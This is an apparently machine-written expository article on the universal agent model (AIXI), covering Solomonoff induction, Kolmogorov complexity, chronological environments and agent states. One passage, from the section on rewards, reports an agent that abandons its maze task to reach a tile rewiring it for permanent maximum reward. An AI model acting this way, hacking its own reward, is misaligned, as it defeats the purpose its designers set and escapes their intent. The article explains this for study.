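# Percepts, actions and learning in the universal agent model

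## Where the agent model comes from and the mathematics it uses

Universal agent theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies an agent acting in an environment whose rules it does not know. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. At each step the agent receives a percept from the environment, consisting of an observation and a number called the reward, and then takes an action. The next percept may depend on that action and on all earlier percepts and actions. The agent has to learn the rules while trying to collect as much reward as it can.

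Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the model in *Universal Intelligence* with a betting game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and the coins, the tossing and the paying out make up the environment. With fair coins, the player should always guess one head, which comes up half the time, while zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased toward one side, another guess pays better, and a player who keeps count can find this out after some rounds.

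This description does not depend on how the agent works internally. Legg and Hutter allow it to be a human pushing buttons, or a program that ignores the coins and prints the digits of √e. They kept the agent this general because they wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which share neither senses nor hardware. A test tied to one ability can also become outdated. Mental arithmetic once seemed a hallmark of intelligence, but any calculator can now do it. Some years earlier, Hutter had also argued that a theorist who starts from any system with an input and an output does not have to define intelligence before developing the theory.

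The model includes a reward because the agent may not understand instructions. A trainer can't explain to a dog what a trick is for, so the trainer gives it treats, and the dog has to work out what earns them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this method has a drawback, which is well known from animal experiments. An agent that does badly may have failed at the task or may never have discovered what the task was, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

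### Two roots

The model comes partly from the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The book defines an agent as a map from each sequence of percepts it might have received to its next action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, credits the textbook with the view that all of artificial intelligence is the design and study of such agents. Legg and Hutter point out that reinforcement learning uses the same arrangement, as does control theory, which calls the agent a controller and the environment a plant.

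If the designer knows the environment's probabilities, they can in principle calculate the best map, though the calculation may be long. Hutter notes that this part is ordinary sequential decision theory and contains nothing new. The difficulty arises when nobody knows the probabilities.

The second root deals with that difficulty in a simpler setting. In "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" (1964), Ray Solomonoff addressed the problem of predicting the next symbol of a sequence without knowing the process that generates it. His solution was to consider every program that could have produced the symbols seen so far and give shorter programs more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the background of his theory to Epicurus and William of Ockham. The method works for an observer who only watches, such as a weather forecaster, whose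 forecast does not change the weather. It does not cover a chess player, whose every move changes the position to which the opponent replies.

Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. He separated passive problems, in which the system's output has no influence on the environment, from active ones such as game playing, which do not reduce to prediction. He then made Solomonoff's probabilities conditional on the agent's actions and used them in place of the true probabilities that decision theory had needed. The resulting agent was later named AIXI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, the construction is compatible with Russell's account of rational agents but adds that rational behaviour includes being an ideal scientist. It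 is far from a blueprint for building such an agent, since no computer can carry out the calculation in general.

Legg and Hutter later used the framework to define a measure of intelligence, which sums an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments with bounded total reward and gives simpler environments more weight. *Symbolic Machine Learning* (Železný, 2018), a course text from the Czech Technical University in Prague, starts from the same exchange of percepts and actions and derives concept learning from it, which means learning a rule that sorts objects into classes.

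### Chain rule and Bayes' rule

The chain rule gives the probability of a whole sequence as a product, with one factor for each symbol:

P(x_1 x_2 x_3) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · P(x_3 | x_1 x_2), and so on for longer sequences.

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. The chain rule also works when events depend on earlier ones, so it suits an environment with a memory. In a history of percepts and actions, some factors belong to the environment and the others to the agent.

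The rule also works in reverse. The probability of the next symbol, given the symbols before it, is the probability of the sequence with that symbol divided by the probability of the sequence without it: P(x_3 | x_1 x_2) = P(x_1 x_2 x_3) / P(x_1 x_2). Assigning a probability to every finite sequence therefore also gives a prediction of what follows each one.

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change a belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data x:

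P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x).

Here P(H) is the belief in hypothesis H before seeing the data x, called the prior, and P(x | H) is the probability of x under H. The denominator P(x) is the average of P(x | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Rathmanner and Hutter call this average the Bayes mixture, and its usual symbol is ξ.

Suppose the player in the coin game thinks both coins might have two heads, and gives this a prior of 1/10 and fair coins a prior of 9/10. The first toss shows two heads, which is certain if the coins are two-headed and has probability 1/4 if they are fair. So P(x) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the belief in two-headed coins rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.325, about 0.31. A second pair of heads raises it to 0.64. The player's best guess about the next result already changes after the first pair. Before the game, one head was the most probable result,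 at 0.45 against 0.325 for two heads. After the first pair, two heads is the most probable, at 0.48 against 0.35 for one head.

The hypotheses must exclude one another, their priors must sum to one, and the true hypothesis must be on the list. This last condition is the hardest to meet. If one coin is fair and the other has two heads, a case the player never considered, the first tail rules out the two-headed pair and leaves the player certain that both coins are fair. Thousands of rounds without a double tail cannot change the player's mind, because no other hypothesis is left. The remedy is a longer list, and the theory uses the longest one it can still handle mathematically, a list of computer programs.

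### Universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is an idealised computer with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The widely accepted Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a human can. A universal Turing machine U reads a description of any other machine T at the start of its input and then imitates T on the rest, much as one laptop can run both a chess program and a payroll program.

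Fixing one universal machine provides a single language for writing every hypothesis, including those that involve chance. Legg and Hutter require only that an environment's probabilities be computable. A very short program can compute the probability of each result in an endless series of fair coin tosses, even though no program can be expected to print the results themselves.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

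K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program that prints the random number has to contain it. For a string of a trillion zeros, the program needs about 40 bits to state the count, plus a few instructions for the loop. A string may also look disordered and still have low complexity. Železný's slides for *Symbolic Machine Learning* give the example of the digits of π, which a short program can calculate to any length. There are 2^k binary strings of length k and only 2^k − 1 binary programs shorter than k bits, so at every length at least one string has no program shorter than itself.

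The same measure applies to hypotheses. The complexity K(ν) of a candidate environment ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The theory gives ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This quantifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial of degree four that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Both rules fit the data, but the polynomial takes longer to write down, so it gets a lower prior weight.

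No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then call it on all strings in order and print the first string whose complexity is at least n. The second program's length would be the length of the first, plus about log n bits to state n and a fixed number of bits for the search. For any given first program, this total is less than n when n is large enough, so a program shorter than n bits would print a string that no program shorter than n bits can print. When n is a billion, for example, log n is only about 30, so the contradiction arises unless the first program is enormous. One can still approximate K from above by running all candidate programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This length eventually falls to K, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

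K also depends on the choice of U. Let U′ be a second universal machine, and q a program that makes U′ imitate U. Any program for U then runs on U′ with q in front of it, so

K_U′(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(q).

The length of q is the same for every x. If q takes 500 bits, moving from U to U′ raises no string's complexity by more than 500 bits, which hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter are more guarded, noting that every string has complexity 1 on some universal machine, because a designer can build the string into the machine. They exclude such cases by assuming a "natural" machine, one for which short interpreters to and from other natural machines exist. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural" and that looking for the most natural machine is circular.

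This concession matters more for an agent than for someone measuring the complexity of long strings. An extra 500 bits can divide a hypothesis's prior weight by 2^500, and an agent just starting out has very few observations with which to correct that.

### Semimeasures

In an ordinary probability distribution over binary sequences, the probability that a sequence begins with 00 equals the probability that it begins with 000 plus the probability that it begins with 001. Solomonoff's probabilities do not add up this way. If we choose the program for U by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a program p comes up with probability 2^(−length(p)), and M(00) is the probability that the output begins with 00.

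Some programs print 00 and then either stop or run forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards M(00) but not towards M(000) or M(001), so M(000) + M(001) < M(00). This example comes from a lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague. A function that can lose probability in this way, but never gain any, is called a semimeasure.

Suppose the programs whose output begins with 00 have a total weight of 1/4, of which 1/8 belongs to programs that print 0 next and 1/16 to programs that print 1 next. The next symbol is then 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 belongs to programs that print nothing more. We cannot simply exclude these programs, because no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never print again from one that is merely slow. The probabilities can be rescaled to sum to one, but Železný notes that M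 then loses the property that a computer can approximate it from below. Prediction does not require rescaling, and in this example 0 is twice as probable as 1 with or without it.

### Notation

Hutter's early papers begin each cycle with the agent's action, written y, while Legg and Hutter, as well as Železný, begin with the percept. According to a course page from the Czech Technical University in Prague, the percept-first order is more natural for reinforcement learning and concept learning. The choice affects little beyond the numbering of the steps, but formulas from the two traditions do not match symbol for symbol. The table uses the percept-first order.

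| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x_t = (o_t, r_t) | Percept | What the environment sends the agent at step t: an observation o_t and a reward r_t |
| a_t | Action | What the agent sends back at step t; in classification, the guessed class |
| x_1 a_1 x_2 a_2 … | History | Everything exchanged so far |
| π | Policy | The rule that gives the agent's next action from the history, or from its state |
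| μ | Environment | The true rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history |
| z_t | Environment state | What the environment must remember of the history in order to produce its next percept |
| s_t | Agent state | Everything the agent has kept from the history by step t |
| h, ν | Hypotheses | h is a rule that assigns classes to observations, ν a complete candidate environment |
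| ξ | Mixture | The average of the candidate environments' predictions, weighted by the agent's belief in each |
| c_t | True class | The correct label of the object observed at step t, unknown to the agent when it guesses |
| K | Kolmogorov complexity | The length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal machine |

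## How agent and environment exchange percepts and actions

At step t, the environment sends the percept x_t and the agent responds with the action a_t. Percepts and actions each come from a fixed finite set. Legg and Hutter give the example of an agent that can move left, right, up or down and receives one of the percepts (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3). The number in each pair is the reward, which is highest for warm.

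In the deterministic case, Hutter models the exchange as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a private work tape, so the two exchange only percepts and actions.

In *AIXIJS*, a thesis about software that runs such agents in a web browser, Aslanides (2016) calls the model dualistic because it separates the agent from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. A robot, for example, can drop a weight on its own processor, but the model has no equivalent. Aslanides also notes that the agent can always take any of its actions. Someone who programs a chess environment must therefore decide what happens after an illegal move, for instance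 that the position stays the same and the reward is low.

### History, policy and environment

A history is either empty or a finite sequence of alternating percepts and actions that starts with a percept. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) allows a history to end with either a percept or an action. The agent moves next if the history ends with a percept, and the environment moves next if it ends with an action or is empty.

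A deterministic policy is a function π that gives one action for every history ending in a percept:

a_t = π(x_1 a_1 … x_{t−1} a_{t−1} x_t).

A random policy assigns a probability to each possible action, written π(a_t | history, x_t), where "history" stands for everything up to and including a_{t−1}. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 at each step. Železný assumes deterministic policies throughout, while Legg and Hutter allow random ones.

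The environment μ is the same kind of function as the agent. For every history that is empty or ends in an action, it assigns a probability μ(x_t | history) to each possible next percept. The history before the first percept is empty, so that percept's probability is μ(x_1).

Because a policy depends on the whole history, it can produce different actions for the same percept at different times, as with the player who keeps count in the coin game. Železný describes this dependence on past experience as the first sign of learning in the model.

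Even small sets of symbols allow a great many policies. Suppose there are two percepts and two actions. A deterministic agent's earlier actions follow from the percepts it has received, so over three steps it must have an action for each of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 percept sequences. This gives 2^14, or 16,384, possible policies. Over ten steps, the number of policies has 616 digits.

A policy must also cover histories that its own choices rule out. An agent that always responds to percept 1 with action 1 will never reach a history that begins 1, 0, but its policy must still include an action for that case. Alexander and colleagues adopt this convention from Legg and Hutter because it simplifies many definitions.

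If the agent guesses zero heads in the coin game with fair coins, the environment returns the percept (0 heads, reward 1) with probability 1/4, (1 head, reward 0) with probability 1/2, or (2 heads, reward 0) with probability 1/4. Legg and Hutter's printed formula for this game mistakenly gives each of the two losing percepts probability 3/4, which is their combined probability, so the total comes to 7/4.

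### Which probabilities the agent controls

The chain rule splits the probability of a history into factors, and each factor belongs to one side:

P(x_1 a_1 x_2 a_2 …) = μ(x_1) · π(a_1 | x_1) · μ(x_2 | x_1 a_1) · π(a_2 | x_1 a_1 x_2) · …

Suppose the first percept is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The agent copies it with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the opposite symbol. The environment then returns the agent's action as the next percept with probability 0.9. The history 1, 1, 1 (percept, action, percept) has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The table lists the four histories that begin with 1.

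| x_1, a_1, x_2 | Environment: x_1 | Agent: a_1 | Environment: x_2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

These add up to 0.5. The four histories that begin with 0 mirror them and supply the other half.

The agent controls only the column with its own action. Suppose that a second percept of 1 brings a reward and a second percept of 0 brings none. With the copying policy, the second percept is 1 with probability 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.5. An agent that always sends 1, whatever it sees, raises this to 0.9, which is the highest probability any policy can achieve. No policy affects the first percept. Železný adds that the agent generally does not know the environment's factors, so it must experiment to find which policy makes the good histories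 probable.

Alexander and colleagues group the factors by side and prove that the probability of any history is an agent part times an environment part. For the history 1, 1, 1, the agent part is 0.8 and the environment part is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

They use this to settle a question about random policies. Imagine someone who tosses a coin once, before the first step, to decide whether to copy every percept or reverse every percept. A policy as defined above has nowhere to store the result of the toss, since it is only a function of the history. Alexander and colleagues show that a suitable function of the history behaves in exactly the same way. If the candidate policies π_1, π_2, … have starting weights w_1, w_2, …, the combined policy takes action a with probability

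Σ w_i · (agent part of the history followed by a, under π_i) / Σ w_i · (agent part of the history, under π_i).

This is Bayes' rule applied to which policy is acting. In the example, the first action is a copy or a reversal with probability 1/2 each. If it is a copy, the reversing policy's agent part becomes 0, and the combined policy copies from then on. The toss doesn't need to be recorded separately because the history shows its result. The environment part is the same for every candidate, so the combined policy's expected total reward is the weighted average of the candidates' expected total rewards.

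Some programs, however, do not fit the definition. Alexander and colleagues mention an agent that reads the computer's clock and follows one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon. Because the model has no clock, it cannot represent this agent.

### No percept depends on a later action

The definition of μ above works one step at a time. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) instead define an environment by the probabilities of whole sequences of percepts, given whole sequences of actions. In the percept-first order, we can write this probability as μ(x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}), which equals the environment part of a history.

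Defined this way, an environment needs an extra requirement, the chronological condition:

Σ over x_t of μ(x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}) = μ(x_1 … x_{t−1} ‖ a_1 … a_{t−2}).

The action a_{t−1} appears only on the left. Summing the probabilities of everything that could follow a_{t−1} gives the probability of the percepts that came before it, whichever action a_{t−1} was. In the echo example, the first percept is 1 with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 if the agent then sends 1, and 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 if it then sends 0.

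The condition excludes, for example, an "environment" whose first percept always equals the agent's first action, even though the percept comes first. If it were paired with an agent that always sends the opposite of what it has just received, the first percept would have to both equal the first action and differ from it, so no history would be possible. The step-by-step definition satisfies the condition automatically, because μ(x_t | history) does not depend on anything that comes after x_t.

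An environment can predict the agent and still satisfy the condition. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has noticed a player's habit can choose a reply before the player moves. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses a more extreme case in one of its proofs, an environment that contains a complete copy of the agent's policy. It gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has deviated. This environment is still chronological, since each reward depends only on actions the agent has already taken.

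For semimeasures, which can lose probability from one step to the next, the sum on the left may be less than the right-hand side. *On the Computability of AIXI* therefore states the condition in a form that covers both measures and semimeasures. When the percept comes first in each cycle, the condition is that if two sequences of actions agree up to a_{t−1}, the percepts x_1 … x_t have the same probability under both.

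### Actions are inputs to the environment

The double bar separates the percepts, which receive probabilities from μ, from the actions, which do not. Many authors write a single bar instead, which Aslanides calls an abuse of notation. A conditional probability P(A | B) is normally the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of B. When B is an action, μ provides no probability to divide by, because it describes how the environment responds to each action but not how likely the agent is to choose it.

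In the echo example, the environment parts of the eight histories add up to 2. They form two distributions over percepts, one for a_1 = 0 and one for a_1 = 1, each summing to 1. We get a single distribution over histories only when we multiply by the agent's factors. Železný uses μ for this joint distribution, so his μ includes the policy.

With both a policy and an environment, we can compare the two kinds of probability. The environment gives μ(x_1 = 1 ‖ a_1 = 1) = 0.5, because the first percept does not depend on the action that follows it. In the joint distribution, x_1 = 1 and a_1 = 1 occur together with probability 0.4, and a_1 = 1 has probability 0.5, so P(x_1 = 1 | a_1 = 1) = 0.8. Both figures are correct. Someone who sees only that the agent sent 1 can infer that it probably copied a 1, but the agent's decision to send 1 could not have made that percept more likely. An agent that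 treats its own actions as evidence can confuse the two probabilities.

The joint distribution and the environment assign the same probability to the percept that follows an action, given the full history before it: P(x_2 = 1 | x_1 = 1, a_1 = 1) = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. But the joint distribution determines this probability only for actions that the policy sometimes takes. If the agent always copies the percept, the history 1, 0 has probability zero, and the joint distribution gives 0/0 for the next percept. The environment still assigns probability 0.9 to a second percept of 0. An agent needs such probabilities to compare its usual action with one it has never tried.

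### Who moves first

Alexander and colleagues have the environment send the first percept, as do Železný, and Legg and Hutter. Aslanides, and Veness and colleagues, have the agent act first, as in Hutter's early papers. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) also use this order in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, and say they chose it purely for convenience. Legg and Hutter likewise do not consider starting with a percept a serious restriction.

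| | Environment first | Agent first |
|---|---|---|
| History | x_1 a_1 x_2 a_2 … | a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2 … |
| Known to the agent when it chooses a_t | x_1 … x_t and a_1 … a_{t−1} | x_1 … x_{t−1} and a_1 … a_{t−1} |
| Actions that can affect x_t | a_1 … a_{t−1} | a_1 … a_t |
| First reward that a_t can affect | r_{t+1} | r_t |

We can turn an environment-first exchange into an agent-first one by adding a dummy first action, which the environment ignores, and raising the index of every other action by one. In the echo example, the history 1, 1, 1 becomes dummy, 1, 1, 1, and its probability, 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, is still 0.36. To turn an agent-first exchange into an environment-first one, we add a dummy first percept, which is always the same and carries a reward of 0, and raise the index of every other percept by one. Neither change gives the agent any new information or opportunity.

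The choice does affect sums over a fixed number of steps. When the agent moves first, each of its m actions can influence the total r_1 + … + r_m. When the environment moves first, the agent cannot influence r_1, and a_m comes too late to affect the sum. An agent-first formula for m steps therefore corresponds to an environment-first formula for m + 1 steps.

### Why the reward is part of the percept

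Legg and Hutter prefer to give the agent a fixed instruction, to collect as much reward as possible, and to let the environment determine what earns it. They reject building the goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one goal. Under their approach, the same agent can face a chess problem or a maze, and testing it on something new only requires specifying a new environment.

Hutter reached the same arrangement from the theory of prediction, where a forecaster suffers a loss that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and must know in advance how large each loss would be. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* removes this requirement by including the loss in the percept. The environment gives probability zero to any percept whose loss is wrong for the history so far. An agent that learns to predict its percepts therefore also learns the losses,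 so the unknown goal becomes part of the unknown environment. Rewards work the same way with the sign reversed.

Železný points out that the observation and the reward in the same percept can depend on each other. In the coin game, the guess and the number of heads together determine the reward.

This arrangement assumes that a single number at each step can express how well things are going, that something outside the agent calculates the number, and that the agent always receives it. A gardener who wants the trees to thrive long after her death has a different kind of goal, since she will never observe whether she has achieved it. We can represent her in the model only by rewarding something she does observe, such as healthy saplings.

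The agent also tries to maximize the reward it receives, regardless of what the designer meant that reward to measure. Aslanides demonstrates this with an agent that looks for a reward dispenser in a maze of tiles. One tile modifies the agent so that all its later percepts carry the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead, and it searches for the dispenser normally until this tile is within six steps. Then it goes straight to the tile and no longer does anything useful. This behavior is correct under the model, since no other course of action would have brought the agent more reward.

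### Exchanging the roles of agent and environment

Without the reward, the definitions of policy and environment have the same form. Hutter remarked on this symmetry in 2000, and Abel and colleagues state it exactly. They use a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment takes any history ending in an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Both functions also cover the empty history, so either the agent or the environment can move first. Swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. In the echo example, the agent that copies with probability 0.8 becomes an environment that echoes with probability 0.8, and the environment becomes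 an agent that copies with probability 0.9.

Because of the symmetry, any measure of how strongly one side influences the other also works in reverse. An existing measure, empowerment, captures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Both are measured in bits of directed information. This is the sum, over all steps, of how much one side's signals so far reduce uncertainty about the other side's next signal, once the other side's earlier signals are known.

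In the echo example, the first percept gives 0.28 bits of information about the action, and the action gives 0.36 bits about the second percept to someone who already knows the first. Abel and colleagues prove that the two directions add up to the total information that the percepts and actions carry about each other. Here the total is 0.64 bits. With a single two-valued action it cannot exceed 1 bit, so the two kinds of influence can compete. An agent that always copies the first percept takes in one bit from it, but its action then gives no further information about the second percept. An agent that ignores the first percept and tosses a fair coin takes in nothing, and its action gives 0.53 bits about the second percept.

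The exchange is asymmetric because only the agent receives a reward. Hutter's practical reason is that humans will eventually be the environment an artificial agent communicates with, and they want to decide what counts as good. He adds that the environment may also learn from the agent by treating part of each action as a reward, as a shopkeeper treats a customer's payments, though the model does not require this.

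## What the agent and the environment remember

With two percepts and two actions, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so there are 4^t histories of t steps. That is about a million after ten steps and about 10^60 after a hundred. No agent could store a separate action for each one. It also could not learn by noting what usually follows a given history, because each history is longer than the one before and so none ever repeats, as Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*.

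Most differences between histories have no effect on what happens next. A state is a label shared by histories that lead to the same future behaviour. For the environment, two histories can share a label if the probabilities of all later percepts are the same under both, whatever the agent does from then on. Having the same probabilities for only the next percept is not enough. A safe with a two-digit code may show the same blank display after a correct first digit as after a wrong one, but the two cases need different labels because the correct second digit opens the safe in only one of them.

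### Environment states

Železný describes the environment with two rules. The percept rule μ(x_t | z_t) gives the probability of each percept in the current state z_t. The state update P(z_t | z_{t−1}, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) gives the probability of each new state given the previous state, percept and action. The initial state z_1 is a fixed dummy value.

In a copying game, the environment sends a random bit at each step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 by answering with the bit before the one it just received. If the bits are 1, 0, 0, 1, the right answers at steps 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0 and 0. The environment needs only four states, because its state at step t consists of the previous bit o_{t−1} and whether the agent's last answer was right. Whether that answer was right determines the reward r_t, and the environment compares o_{t−1} with the agent's next answer.

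This description covers every environment in the model if the number of states is unlimited. We can let the state be the whole history, so that each update just adds the latest percept and action to the end:

z_t = z_{t−1} followed by (x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Železný then assumes that the number of states stays below a fixed bound, however long the exchange lasts. This rules out some very simple environments, such as one that ignores the agent and sends the digits of π one by one. A short program can generate these digits, which never settle into a repeating pattern. But a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. An environment can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and still need unlimited memory. Železný accepts the restriction because practical tasks have far fewer states than histories.

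He also removes x_{t−1} from the state update, so influence runs only from states to percepts. He describes this as a further loss of generality, though a larger state can make up for nearly all of it. In the copying game, the environment could draw each bit one step early and store it in the state, which takes eight states instead of four. The initial state would then have to be random, since it would contain the first bit.

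A state can also be enlarged to hold a short memory, such as the previous state and action. If an environment has 10 states and the agent has 4 actions, the enlarged state has at most 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 values. Železný avoids the clumsy notation this requires by writing the earlier state and action directly into the percept rule, so the observation depends on z_t and a_{t−1}, and the reward depends on z_{t−1} and a_{t−1}.

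### Markov and partly observed processes

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the latest observation tells the agent everything about the past that matters for the future:

μ(x_t | history) = μ(x_t | o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

Hutter's example of an MDP is chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, where the board position is enough to predict what comes next. Classical physics comes close but needs two observations, since a single photograph of a ball shows where it is but not which way it is moving. The copying game also needs two. We could make any environment an MDP by treating the whole history as the observation, but then no observation would occur twice, so the agent could not learn from repetition.

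In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines a POMDP by the joint probability of the next state and the next observation, given the current state and action. Železný's finite environments are POMDPs. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

### The agent's state and its past actions

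The agent also has a state, s_t, which it updates with each percept and uses to choose its action:

s_t = U(s_{t−1}, x_t)

a_t = π(s_t, o_t).

Železný also bounds the number of agent states. He says π could depend on s_t alone, because U can store the observation in the state. He writes o_t separately because some agents, such as a classifier after training, keep the same state while the observations change. The agent's state may also contain a hypothesis about the environment.

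The update doesn't include the agent's own actions, even though they often determine what a percept means. In the copying game, the agent can learn nothing about the rule from a reward of 1 unless it knows which bit it sent. In an older version of his text, Železný explains why a deterministic agent can leave its actions out. When x_t arrives, the agent still has s_{t−1}. If this state includes the last observation, the agent can recompute its last action as π(s_{t−1}, o_{t−1}). It can recover older actions in the same way if it has kept the states and observations that produced them.

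This doesn't work for a random policy. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two levers, and then a light comes on. Running the policy again gives each lever probability 1/2, which doesn't tell the agent which one it pulled. It has to record the action, so the update becomes

s_t = U(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, x_t).

Sinha and Mahajan use this form. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) includes the action in the update even though all its agents are deterministic. Alternatively, the agent can toss the coin while updating its state and store the result. This makes its action a deterministic function of its state again, so the agent can recompute the action later.

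Random policies are useful mainly to agents that forget. Sinha and Mahajan note that an agent that remembers its whole history loses nothing by being deterministic. They contrast this with an agent that has no memory and no informative observations, in an environment with three hidden states and two actions. That agent's best fixed rule is to take one of the actions with probability about 0.39. Similarly, suppose a robot must turn left at one junction and right at another that looks identical. If it can't remember where it is, always turning the same way fails at one of the junctions, but tossing a coin at each will sometimes get it through both.

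### Histories, beliefs and summaries

Authors use the word "state" for several kinds of memory. Some mean the full history. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in their textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, use "belief state" for everything the agent has remembered, such as its position in a list of instructions, the place where a delivery robot left a parcel, or a model of the world.

One of their examples is a household agent that stocks up on toilet paper when it has fewer than five dozen rolls and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. The agent can store the last 20 prices, or it can keep a single number and move it one-twentieth of the way towards each new price. The single number is easier to keep but gives a slightly different average. Suppose the price has long been 1.00 and then drops permanently to 0.80. An agent that stores 20 prices treats 0.80 as a bargain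 for 11 days, while one that keeps the single number does so for 15.

In the literature on POMDPs, "belief state" has a narrower meaning. It is the probability of each hidden environment state, given the history. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the standard method of updating it by Bayes' rule. If b_{t−1}(z) is the old probability of state z, the new probability of z′ is proportional to

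Σ over z of b_{t−1}(z) · P(z′, x_t | z, a_{t−1}),

and the agent rescales the results so that they sum to one. It can then discard the history, because the old belief, the last action and the new percept are enough for the next update.

Suppose a prize is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Each time the agent listens, it gets a hint that is correct with probability 0.8. After one hint of "left", the probability that the prize is behind the left door is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A hint of "right" would then bring it back to 0.8. The probability depends only on the lead, which is the number of "left" hints minus the number of "right" hints. The table compares three kinds of memory in this game.

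| What the agent keeps | After left, left, right, left | Possible values after t hints |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | left, left, right, left | 2^t |
| Probability of the left door | 0.94 | t + 1 |
| Last hint only | left | 2 |

The environment in this example has only two hidden states, but an agent that keeps listening needs more and more values to hold the exact probability. An agent can therefore need unlimited memory to predict a finite environment exactly. It can need much less to act well. Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and each step of delay reduces the value of the prize by 5%. The best policy is then to listen until one side leads by two hints and open the door on that side. To follow this policy, the agent only has to distinguish five values of the lead, from −2 to 2.

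To calculate a belief state, the agent has to know the environment's probabilities. An agent that is still learning doesn't know them, and Sinha and Mahajan give this as a reason to look for other summaries.

### When a summary loses nothing

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent can plan with only a summary of its history and still find a policy as good as the best one based on full histories. The summary and the next action must determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary.

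In the copying game, the last two bits satisfy both conditions. The update drops the older bit and adds the new one, so s_t = (o_{t−1}, o_t), and the policy returns the first bit of the pair. This agent has four states and is right every time after the first step. An agent that acts only on the current bit is right half the time. A window of recent observations can fail in the door game, where the last three hints don't reveal the lead because it also depends on earlier hints.

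In other environments, no finite memory is enough. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells in which the agent starts at cell 1. The correct action is 0 in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and 1 in all other cells. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell. A wrong action gives a reward of -1 and sends the agent back to cell 1. The agent sees one of two colours in each cell. If we simplify the game by making all the cells look alike, an agent that makes no mistakes receives the same percept at every step.

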